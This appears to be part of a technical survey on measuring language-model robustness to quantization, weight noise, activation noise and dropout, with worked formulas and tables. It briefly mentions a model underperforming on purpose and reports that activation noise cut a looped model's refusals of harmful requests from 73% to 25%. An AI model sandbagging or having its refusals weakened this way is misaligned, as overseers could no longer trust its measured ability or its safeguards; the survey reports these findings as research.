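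The floor has to come from the same engine and the same version of the model. One 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21 answers. It ran on llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model changed none, so zero is a more relevant floor than the 20 answers that changed when the smaller model's 4-bit version restarted.

A single restart can also be misleading. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers. They recommend restarting several times and reporting the largest difference. The total effect of quantization varied much less. The three runs differed from one fixed run of the original model on 137, 139 and 137 answers. The floor therefore matters most for claims about particular questions, because a restart affects which near-ties flip more than how many.

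Some set-ups have no measurable floor. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), a decision model with 421 million weights gave the same 2,294 answers when the batch size or question order changed. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a small sentiment model to run on other software, as developers do for phones. Repeating the original run changed no decisions, and neither did any of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic. Both studies used 32-bit numbers for these checks, which probably helped, because rounding differences are much smaller at that precision. Models that write long answers may have a far higher floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a comparison of five engines in which the choice of engine alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

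A researcher shouldn't subtract every kind of variation. Quantization software often sets its rounding steps by running a small sample of inputs through the model, which is called calibration. Rane made two 8-bit versions of the same image classifier, each calibrated on a different sample of 256 images. One version disagreed with the original on 4.07% of images, and the two versions disagreed with each other on 3.44%. With another 8-bit method on the sentiment model, the corresponding figures were 2.12% and 1.91%. Subtracting 3.44 from 4.07 would wrongly suggest that quantization changed almost nothing. Each version is fixed, so its rerun floor is zero. A new calibration sample produces a different perturbation, much as a new random seed produces different noise. The disagreement between versions therefore shows how far the result applies to other versions made in the same way.

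### Scores above the clean run

Retention slightly above 100% is common when many answers are near-ties, and the rerun floor may explain it. A low clean score also makes such a result more likely, because a model that gets 10 of 100 questions right can lose at most 10 correct answers but gain up to 90.

Much larger gains appear in Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and asked how often the noise made a model better. Their measure, solution density, is the probability that a random perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

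δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the original weights, s for the score on a task, and ε for noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight. Density rose with model size at every margin plotted, including a gain of five points. Among 500 perturbations of each model, the share that matched or beat the original on the GSM8K word problems rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

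These percentages should also be compared with reruns of the clean model. Because Gan and Isola measured density with random sampling (a temperature of 1) instead of greedy decoding, the clean model's score would vary from run to run, and a perturbation with no effect would match or beat a given clean score about half the time. Compared with that rate, 64% and 60% are good evidence that large models tolerate this amount of noise, but weak evidence that the noise improves them. The five-point margin is a stricter test, provided there are enough questions that two clean runs rarely differ by that much.

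Gan and Isola also argue that the perturbed models are specialists, better at one task and worse at others. They ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, ordering the sentences of a story and classifying chemical reactions. They calculated spectral discordance, which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Discordance rose with model size, which fits the idea of specialists, but rankings based on luck would also be unrelated. Scoring each perturbation on two halves of the same test could separate the two explanations, since a real specialist should rank highly on both.

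Gan and Isola built a method called RandOpt to exploit the better perturbations. It typically tries 5,000 random perturbations, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by taking a vote over the outputs of those 50 perturbed models. On Countdown, this raised the score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 10.8% to 63.6%, a retention of 589%.

### How much of the gain is answer format

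Some of RandOpt's improvement comes from writing the answer in the required format. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K results for Qwen2.5 3B, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had solved the problem but the strict checker had rejected its answer, for instance because it lacked the marker required before the final number. On another 12.3%, the original was wrong and RandOpt was right. On 0.7%, the original was right and RandOpt was wrong. About three fifths of the newly correct answers thus came from fixing the format.

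These figures imply a clean score of about 56% under the strict checker, but the paper's main results give the same model 79.8% on the same test. RandOpt's retention is 155% against the 56% baseline and 109% against the 79.8% baseline. Better formatting is useful if another program has to read the answers, but it isn't better reasoning. Scoring both runs with a strict and a lenient checker separates formatting gains from reasoning gains.

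Better guessing can also look like a gain in ability. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, repeated the experiments with the original code. On the chemistry task, which has ten classes, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 6.3% in the clean run and 31.9% with RandOpt. Retention is about 506%, but always naming the most common class also scores exactly 31.9%. Chance-corrected retention is meaningless here because the clean score is below chance. Noise can also raise the score of a model that was underperforming on purpose.

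### A clean model that also votes

RandOpt combines 50 answers, while an ordinary clean run gives one. For a fair comparison, the clean model should also answer several times, with some randomness, and take a majority vote. Gan and Isola included such a baseline and found it weaker than RandOpt in most cases. Dufour and colleagues found it much stronger. Both teams tested the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 Instruct:

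| Test | Results from | Clean, one answer | Clean, majority vote | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Gan and Isola | 64.8% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| Countdown | Dufour and colleagues | 66.6% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| GSM8K | Gan and Isola | 82.9% | 81.4% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K | Dufour and colleagues | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| MATH-500 | Gan and Isola | 60.6% | 61.5% | 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | Dufour and colleagues | 51.0% | 67.3% | 70.0% |

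The teams report similar scores for RandOpt, but their scores for the clean vote on Countdown differ by 25 points. Compared with the stronger baseline, perturbing the weights adds nothing on Countdown, 0.6 points on GSM8K, and 2.7 points on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

Dufour and colleagues also left the weights alone and added random numbers to the model's output scores, using the same numbers for every token and question. After the same selection and voting, this did about as well as RandOpt, with no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from producing varied answers and voting on them. Weaker models are a partial exception. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 12.5% to 24.9% with voting alone and to 33.2% with RandOpt, so choosing good perturbations did help. Better models may still exist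 close to the original weights, but they aren't needed to explain the gains.

### Picking the best of many seeds

A random seed determines which noise the software adds. A researcher who tries many seeds and reports the best one will find an improvement even if none exists. Suppose each of 1,000 seeds changes 20 answers on a 200-question test, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Most scores will be within about two points of the clean score, but the best of the 1,000 will probably be about seven points above it by luck.

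New questions reveal how much of the gain is real. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, chose the best of 1,000 random perturbations of Qwen2.5 models and tested the winner on questions that had played no part in the choice. Their accuracies, averaged over five repetitions, give these gains over the clean model in percentage points:

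| Test and model size | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | +8.7 | +6.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | +13.6 | +2.4 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | +13.7 | +3.4 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +7.3 | +4.6 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | +5.3 | −1.2 |

Part of the gain was real on Countdown and for the larger model on GSM8K, but it disappeared on MATH-500. Cendra and colleagues also tried a guided search, which uses earlier results to decide which perturbation to test next. A better search can just be better at finding perturbations that score well on the selection questions by chance. For the smallest model on MATH-500, the guided search raised accuracy on the selection questions from 37.0% to 44.6%, while accuracy on new questions fell from 30.7% to 28.6%.

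Dufour and colleagues found a similar gap for OLMo 3 on Countdown. The best single perturbation gained 11 points on the selection questions and 2.4 on new ones. In a separate check on 200 new questions, perturbations from the top 50 averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen ones 69.4% and the clean model 67.7%, so selection had added very little for individual models.

Using more selection questions reduces the problem. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 instead of 200 on GSM8K, the weakest of their nine runs improved from about 68.2% to 70.6% and the strongest from 71.0% to 73.5%.

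The simplest safeguard in a robustness test is to fix the seeds in advance and report the average and spread over all of them. A researcher who wants to claim that one perturbation improves the model, or that one seed is the most damaging, should choose it on one set of questions and test it once on another, because the best or worst of many scores exaggerates the effect.

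## Activation noise: setting the strength and finding where performance fails

A researcher who tests a model by adding noise to its activations has to decide how strong the noise should be. Weak noise changes nothing and very strong noise reduces every model to guessing, so the result at a single strength depends heavily on the strength chosen. Researchers usually test a range of strengths and find where accuracy begins to fall.

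### Running the test

The researcher first decides where to add the noise. Fornasiere and colleagues add it to the attention and feedforward outputs in every layer, just before they join the residual stream, but only at the tokens of one sentence. Chen and colleagues add noise once, after the first layer. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) adds it to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The choice affects the result because later layers can cancel part of the noise added once near the input, while noise added at every layer keeps entering up to the last one.

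The remaining steps are the same for Gaussian noise and dropout:

1. Run the clean model, and record its accuracy and the typical length of its vectors at each place where noise will enter.
2. Choose the tokens to disturb, and decide whether the noise continues while the model writes its answer.
3. Fix a list of random seeds and use the same seeds at every strength, so that neighbouring points on the curve differ only in strength.
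4. Run a coarse sweep, doubling the strength each time, until accuracy reaches the level of guessing.
5. Add finer steps between the last strength with little loss and the first with a large one.
6. Report the accuracy at every strength, with its spread over the seeds.

The finer steps are needed because a model's output often hardly changes under small disturbances and then changes abruptly as they grow. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that gradually moved the activations from those of one prompt to those of another. The output hardly changed within certain regions, but a small step at their boundaries could change it a great deal. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures the width of such a region by rotating an activation vector, without changing its length, until the response passes a threshold.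 A sweep in wide steps can skip over the entire drop in performance, so Fornasiere and colleagues repeated some of their runs with finer steps.

Studies often use three to five seeds per question. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) generated three noisy answers per prompt at each strength, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over five seeds.

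Running a model with more random seeds doesn't make up for testing it on too few questions. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran each model 100 times with fresh dropout, but on only 100 questions for each of two tasks. Averaging 100 runs removes most of the random variation from dropout, but not the variation from the choice of questions, which can still produce a standard error of up to 5 points when accuracy is near 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues used at least 1,000 samples per condition, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 points.

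### Why one standard deviation means different things

Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in a vector. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares that average σ², so:

length of the noise ≈ σ√d

If the vectors have 4,096 numbers, σ = 0.05 gives noise of length 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. Whether this is a lot depends on the length of the vector it disturbs. Relative strength, which Raj reports for steering vectors, takes that length into account and works for noise as well:

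η = ‖added vector‖ / mean length of the residual stream at that layer

The double bars stand for length, and the mean comes from unperturbed runs.

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that across the layers it analysed, the length grew by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. From the embeddings to the final layers the growth is often several orders of magnitude, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). Suppose the mean length is 16 at an early layer and 4.4 times as much at a late one:

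| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the residual stream | 16 | 70.4 |
| Length of noise with σ = 0.05 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Relative strength η | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| σ needed for η = 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A researcher who used σ = 0.05 at both layers might conclude that the late layer is more robust, even though it received less than a quarter of the other layer's relative noise. The same mistake is possible when comparing models. Chen and colleagues found that the length of the activations after the first layer differs widely between model families, with StarCoder and Pythia at the high end and OpenLLaMA at the bottom.

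The strength of the noise also depends on how the activations are averaged. Chen and colleagues scale their noise to the root mean square of all the activations, which a few very long vectors can dominate. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 10 and one has a vector of length 1,000, the mean length is 19.9 but the root mean square length is 100.5. A relative strength of 0.1 then gives noise of length about 2 when scaled to the mean, but about 10 when scaled to the root mean square, which is as long as most of the vectors. Scaling the noise separately for each token avoids this problem.

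Dropout needs no such scaling, because the change it makes is proportional to the activations. An activation x changes by −x when dropout sets it to zero, which has probability p, and by xp / (1 − p) when dropout rescales it. The average squared change is therefore:

p · x² + (1 − p) · x²p² / (1 − p)² = x² · p / (1 − p)

Dropout at rate p changes a vector by about √(p / (1 − p)) times its original length. A rate of 0.1 changes it by about a third of its length, and a rate of 0.5 by about its full length. The vector is whichever one the software applies dropout to, such as the output of one attention part, and not necessarily the residual stream.

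### Equal relative strength can have unequal effects

Relative strength corrects for the size of the activations, but the effect of the noise also depends on how later layers process it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected steering vector through later layers and found that its effect on the activations faded exponentially as they returned towards their clean values. At the same relative strength, a disturbance in an early layer therefore passes through more layers, where it can fade but can also affect more of the model's computation.

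Chen and colleagues used the same relative noise strengths for all their models, and the noise disturbed StarCoder and Pythia most and OpenLLaMA least. They attribute this to models with longer vectors receiving more noise in absolute terms. This is plausible because the noise stays in the residual stream while later layers add their own outputs. If the stream's vector is already long after the first layer, noise proportional to its length may be large compared with everything added later.

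Olszowiec and colleagues found a more extreme case in looped language models, which send each token through the same block of layers several times. They tested eight of these models by adding noise to the state at the start of the loop, scaled to the size of that state. In five of the models, the state contains the prompt, and noise four times as large as the state made all five produce broken or unrelated text. The other three start the loop from random numbers and receive the prompt on every pass, so the noise disturbed only a starting point that held no information about the prompt. Even noise 50 times as large as the state left their rates of broken text and refusals nearly unchanged, although the wording of their answers varied.

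*Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) compares how two looped designs perform when noise half the typical size of the activations is added to the block's output on every pass. Average loss per token rose by 2.86 in the ordinary design (multiplying perplexity by about 17) and by 0.61 in the new one (multiplying it by 1.8). The new design blends each pass's output with the previous state, so only part of the noise enters the next pass. Its advantage was smaller when the noise was added after the blending. A description of the noise is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the relative strength and the exact place where the noise was added.

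### Noise limits for eight models

Fornasiere and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model can identify which of two sentences had its activations disturbed. They first had to find strengths at which the models could still answer questions at all, so they gave eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights a very simple test. The prompt contained two sentences on different topics, such as animals and cities, and the software disturbed the activations for one of them. The model then had to identify the sentence about animals.

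The control test used five pairs of topics, pools of 40 sentences and 20 versions of the prompt, and it always disturbed one of the two sentences. Every model began with perfect accuracy. A model's limit is the last strength before its accuracy first fell below 95%. The table's last column applies the dropout formula above to the dropout limits.

| Model | Noise limit (σ) | Dropout limit (p) | Dropout change relative to the vector |
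|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.014 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.004 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

The noise limits are absolute values of σ, and nobody has divided them by the size of each model's activations, so a limit 22 times as high does not mean Qwen3-32B is 22 times as robust to noise as Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the spread in σ probably comes from the size of the activations. The highest noise limit is 68 times the lowest, but the largest tolerated dropout change is only 2.7 times the smallest. The models also rank differently on the two measures, with Gemma sixth by noise and second by dropout, and Qwen3-14B third by noise and joint last by dropout.

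A model with more layers also receives more total noise at the same σ. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with two places where noise enters, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers. At σ = 0.010, the noise added at each place has a length of about 0.64. The combined length of independent noise vectors grows with the square root of their number, so the 64 vectors together have a length of about 0.64 × √64 = 5.1, before any layer amplifies or cancels them.

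Comparing training stages of one model is safer, since the depth and width stay the same. The noise limit for Olmo 3.1 32B was 0.08 after pretraining, 0.07 after the first round of fine-tuning and 0.08 after the later rounds. The scoring rule made about as much difference. Olmo's limits in the table come from comparing only the scores of the answers "A" and "B". Taking the model's most likely next token as its answer would have given limits of 0.07 for noise and 0.58 for dropout.

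### Retained competence as a check on another result

With strong enough perturbations, all eight models could identify the disturbed sentence with an accuracy of around 80% or more, and most reached 100%. The questions about topics rule out the possibility that the disturbance just draws the model towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question is. The disturbed sentence is the right answer to only half of these questions, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B stayed above 95% on them at the same strengths at which they found the disturbed sentence every time.

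Fornasiere and colleagues used the same kind of check when they showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without a perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper limits, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. To test whether the perturbation simply made "yes" more likely, they also asked questions whose answer was clearly "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French. No model answered "yes" to more than 17.1% of these.

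Very easy questions are suitable for such checks, but they give a generous noise limit, because a single recognizable word may be enough to identify a sentence's topic. The noise also covers only one of the two sentences, so the model can answer by elimination. If the clean sentence is about Rome, the other must be about animals. Because guessing earns 50%, a drop from 100% to 95% is a loss of a tenth of the model's accuracy above chance.

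The limit of σ = 0.22 therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-32B could still solve a mathematics problem at that strength. A researcher who wants to study reasoning under noise needs control questions that require some reasoning.

### Flat curves that don't show robustness

Accuracy can also stay level because it had nowhere to fall. Caiado and Hahsler tested 19 small models, the largest with about 355 million weights, on two true-or-false tasks. In the task they call memory, the model judges whether an answer fits a question and a short passage. In the one they call reasoning, it judges whether a sentence is a sensible continuation of a scene. These are the average accuracies:

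| Dropout rate in attention | Dropout rate in feedforward parts | "Memory" | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Caiado and Hahsler's experiment shows that strong dropout nearly wiped out performance on the memory task, but it contains almost no evidence about reasoning. They conclude that reasoning withstands dropout much better than memory, and uncorrected retention is 98% for reasoning and 66% for memory. However, half the statements in each task are true, so guessing gives a score of 50%. After subtracting chance, memory retention is only 11%, and the reasoning figure is meaningless because the average model scored just 0.8 points above chance before any dropout.

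A sweep can also stop too early. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* reports noise tests on GPT-2 at four strengths, from 5% to 40% of the scale of its embeddings. The largest loss on three multiple-choice tests was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300. On one of the tests, HellaSwag, the clean model scored exactly 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The other results suggest that the model tolerates noise of up to 40%, but they don't show where it would fail because accuracy never fell substantially.

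### Summarizing the whole curve

Researchers who study small changes to a classifier's input had already faced the problem of choosing a strength. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed replacing the score at one strength with a curve over all strengths, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also recommends the full curve. Those curves show how many inputs the classifier still gets right under the worst possible change up to a given size, so they never rise as the size increases. A noise curve shows average accuracy under random changes and may rise in places, but the reasons for showing the full curve are the same.

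Papers often still need a single number, and different summaries can favour different models. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question, on which guessing earns 25%:

| Relative strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 85% | 83% | 75% | 35% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model Y | 85% | 77% | 69% | 61% | 53% | 45% | 37% | 29% | 25% |

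As the noise gets stronger, model X's performance changes little at first and then drops sharply, while model Y's declines steadily. The area in the next table is the average chance-corrected retention over a range of strengths, using linear interpolation between the points.

| Summary | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at strength 0.2 | 83% | 69% |
| Accuracy at strength 0.4 | 35% | 53% |
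| Strength at which 3 points are lost | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Strength at which half the accuracy above chance is lost | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Area from 0 to 0.5 | 69% | 67% |
| Area from 0 to 0.8 | 43% | 47% |

Measuring accuracy at only one strength doesn't show that the ranking reverses where the curves cross, here at about 0.34. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that, for changes to inputs, such reversals can occur between any two sets of strengths that don't overlap. It is possible to construct two classifiers so that one does better at every strength in the first set and the other does better at every strength in the second.

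The half-loss strength doesn't depend on a strength chosen in advance, and it accounts for guessing. But it doesn't show how accuracy fell before the halfway point. Model Y scores better on this measure, although it has already lost 16 points at a strength where model X has lost two. The half-loss strength also can't be calculated if the sweep ends before the model loses half its accuracy, as in the GPT-2 test.

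The area under the curve uses every point, but it doesn't show where performance drops, and it depends on where the sweep ends. Model X may score better if the sweep stops at 0.5 and model Y if it continues to 0.8, even though neither model's answers have changed. The area also gives equal weight to the noise strengths that matter and those at which nobody would use the model.

The best way to summarise the curve depends on what the test is for. Someone who can accept a 3-point drop in capability needs to know the noise strength that causes it, while someone running a validity check like that of Fornasiere and colleagues needs the highest strength at which accuracy stays above the required level. Choosing the summary before running the test prevents a researcher from picking the one that favours a preferred model, and publishing the full curve lets readers calculate the others.

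### When noise produces broken text

A fall in accuracy doesn't show what went wrong. Kulumba and colleagues studied an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. To remove the phrase's effect, they replaced its embeddings with Gaussian noise that had the same standard deviation as the model's embeddings overall. They expected ordinary English, but in six of ten test cases the model produced degenerate text such as repeated characters, fragments of code and HTML tags.

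They then replaced the phrase with random common English words instead of noise and repeated their main measurements, restoring the clean activations at one place in the disturbed model and recording how much of the preference for French returned. Most results differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two methods. But restoring the activations at layer 3 brought back 47% of the preference when the phrase had been replaced with words, and only 1% when it had been replaced with noise. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the noise had removed more than the information they wanted to study, because it had also ruined the neighbouring tokens that later layers needed.

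The changes are harder to notice when the text stays fluent. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, still wrote normal sentences when the noise vector was twice as long as the starting state, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 73% to 25%. Only 12 of the 73 answers that changed from refusals did what the user asked, so counting refusals alone would overstate how willing the model had become to help. In 24 of the others it misread the request as something harmless, and in 25 it began to reason but never reached an answer.

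## Quantization: unchanged accuracy and changed answers

In noise experiments, researchers look for the noise strength at which a model fails. Engineers who quantize a model want to disturb it far less than that, and they usually report the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's. This figure is often 99% or more, even when the two models give different answers to several questions in every hundred.

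### Accuracy targets in MLPerf

MLPerf Inference is a set of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium, in which companies compete to run the same models as fast as possible. Lower precision makes a model faster but can reduce its accuracy, so every entry must also reach an accuracy target. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, the target in the main division is 99% of the 16-bit model's score. An older image test listed in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* results requires 99% of the 32-bit model's 76.46% accuracy, or about 75.7%.

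For GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model added to the tests in round 6.0, MLCommons (2026) gives fixed target scores of 82.92% on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench v6 (programming). The model attempts each question eight times on AIME, five times on GPQA-Diamond and three times on LiveCodeBench, which reduces the effect of luck.

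Low-precision entries meet such targets. AMD ran both Llama 2 70B and GPT-OSS 120B in a 4-bit format in round 6.0. A year earlier, AIwire (2025) quoted Miro Hodak, co-chair of the MLPerf Inference working group, saying that systems using much lower-precision number formats still met the accuracy and quality targets.

A target of keeping 99% of the original model's accuracy limits only the net loss of correct answers. If the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a quantized model that loses 108 of those correct answers and gains 100 others still passes, with 792 correct.

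### How many answers flip

Dutta and colleagues, who introduced the flip count, compared six quantization methods with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly changed by less than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. These are their results for two Llama 2 chat models on MMLU, where the originals scored 47.21% and 63.17%:

| Method | What it rounds | 7B: accuracy change | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change | 70B: flips |
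|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Weights to 8 bits | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes | Weights and activations to 8 bits | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant | Weights and activations to 8 bits | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ | Weights to 4 bits | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ | Weights to 4 bits | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| bitsandbytes | Weights and activations to 4 bits | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

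The number of bits does not reliably predict how many answers flip. On the 7B model, SmoothQuant at 8 bits flipped more answers than any 4-bit method. Some of those flips may come from the software, because Dutta and colleagues ran SmoothQuant on a different inference engine from the other methods. Variation between reruns probably explains little of the rest, since 8-bit GPTQ flipped at most 1.4% of MMLU answers in any of the five chat models.

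Accuracy fell by 2.36 points in the SmoothQuant case, so an engineer might have noticed a problem. In other cases, accuracy didn't change. The 8-bit bitsandbytes version of Yi-6B, another chat model, had the same MMLU score as the original, but 3.62% of its answers flipped. On GSM8K, the school word problems, a Cohere model scored 69.52% both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers flipped.

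Flips were rarer on easy tasks. On TriviaQA, where the two Llama 2 models tested scored between 75% and 82%, flips stayed below 5% even at 4 bits. Flips rose steadily as Dutta and colleagues removed more layers or weights from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, while its accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, lowered the precision of Qwen3-0.6B step by step and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5%, against 49.6% for the 16-bit original, and changed 5.0% of the answers. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions. These counts include changes from one wrong answer to another. With 4-bit weights in groups of 128, accuracy fell to 36.8% and half the answers were different. At 3 bits, the model did no better than chance. Accuracy therefore reveals severe damage, but in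 this model the answers started to change well before accuracy fell.

### KL divergence and perplexity

A flip registers only when the model's final answer changes between right and wrong. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved, whether or not the answer changed:

D<sub>KL</sub>(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

P(v) is the probability that the original model gives to token v, Q(v) is the probability that the quantized model gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

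Suppose the original model gives 60% probability to answer A and 40% to answer B. If a quantized copy gives 45% and 55%, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.55) ≈ 0.05, and the answer changes to B. If another copy gives 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.18, roughly four times as high, but the answer is still A.

Flips and KL divergence can disagree on single questions, but they agree closely when averaged over a benchmark. Dutta and colleagues calculated both on MMLU for each combination of model and quantization method and found a rank correlation of 0.981, so the two measures put the quantized models in almost the same order. Flips are easier to explain to users, while KL divergence also works on ordinary text, which has no right or wrong answers.

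Engineers often check a quantized model on ordinary text with perplexity instead:

perplexity = exp( average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token) )

Perplexity, like accuracy, can stay the same when a model's predictions change, because gains in some places can cancel losses in others. If the original model gives each token of a two-token text a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If the quantized model gives one token 0.8 and the other 0.3125, the product is still 0.25, so the perplexity is still 2. KL divergence is never negative at any token, so a change at one token can't cancel a change at another.

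Dutta and colleagues produced an extreme case by adding Gaussian noise to the log-probabilities of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | KL divergence | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0 | 61.3% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 21.5% |

This exaggerates how much quantization could change unnoticed. A real model's probabilities always add up to 1, and rescaling the noisy ones to do the same would raise perplexity on average. Dutta and colleagues call the noise an analogy and say it is unclear how accurately it represents compression. But when they compared real quantized models with the original token by token, the differences in log-probability were roughly symmetric around zero, which is the condition for them to cancel out.

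### Why gains and losses cancel

It may seem odd that accuracy holds steady while answers change, because one might expect the changes to lower it. A model that gets most questions right has more correct answers that could change than wrong ones. On a four-option test, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Wrong answers change more often than correct ones because the gap in probability between the model's answer and the runner-up is smaller, and so easier to overturn. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. Under 4-bit bitsandbytes, 5.0% of the correct answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

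Out of 1,000 questions, the original model answers about 632 correctly and 368 incorrectly. The quantized model gets 32 (5.0%) of those 632 wrong. It also changes 49 (13.2%) of the 368 wrong answers, and the published flip rate implies that about 24 of these become correct. That is about half, whereas choosing randomly among the other three options would make a third correct, so the original model's second choice is evidently often the correct answer. In total, 56 answers flip between correct and incorrect, for a net loss of eight correct answers.

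Quantization does not necessarily correct as many answers as it spoils. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly has few wrong answers that could become right, and very coarse rounding pushes any model's accuracy towards that of guessing.

### A formula for the chance of a flip

Under simple assumptions, we can state exactly how margins relate to flips. Suppose a model scores two options and picks the higher-scoring one. Let m be the correct option's score minus the other's. The model is right when m is positive, and |m| is the margin. Quantization changes the difference to m + ε. Assume ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent of m.

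If m is positive, the answer flips when m + ε falls below zero:

P(flip) = P(ε < −m) = P(ε/σ < −m/σ) = Φ(−m/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. If m is negative, the answer flips when ε exceeds |m|, which has the same probability because the curve is symmetric. Both cases therefore give:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

| Margin | 0 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
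|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

The predicted number of flips on a test is the sum of each question's chance of flipping. If 100 questions have a margin of 1σ and 900 have a margin of 3σ, the formula predicts about 16 flips from the first group and one from the second.

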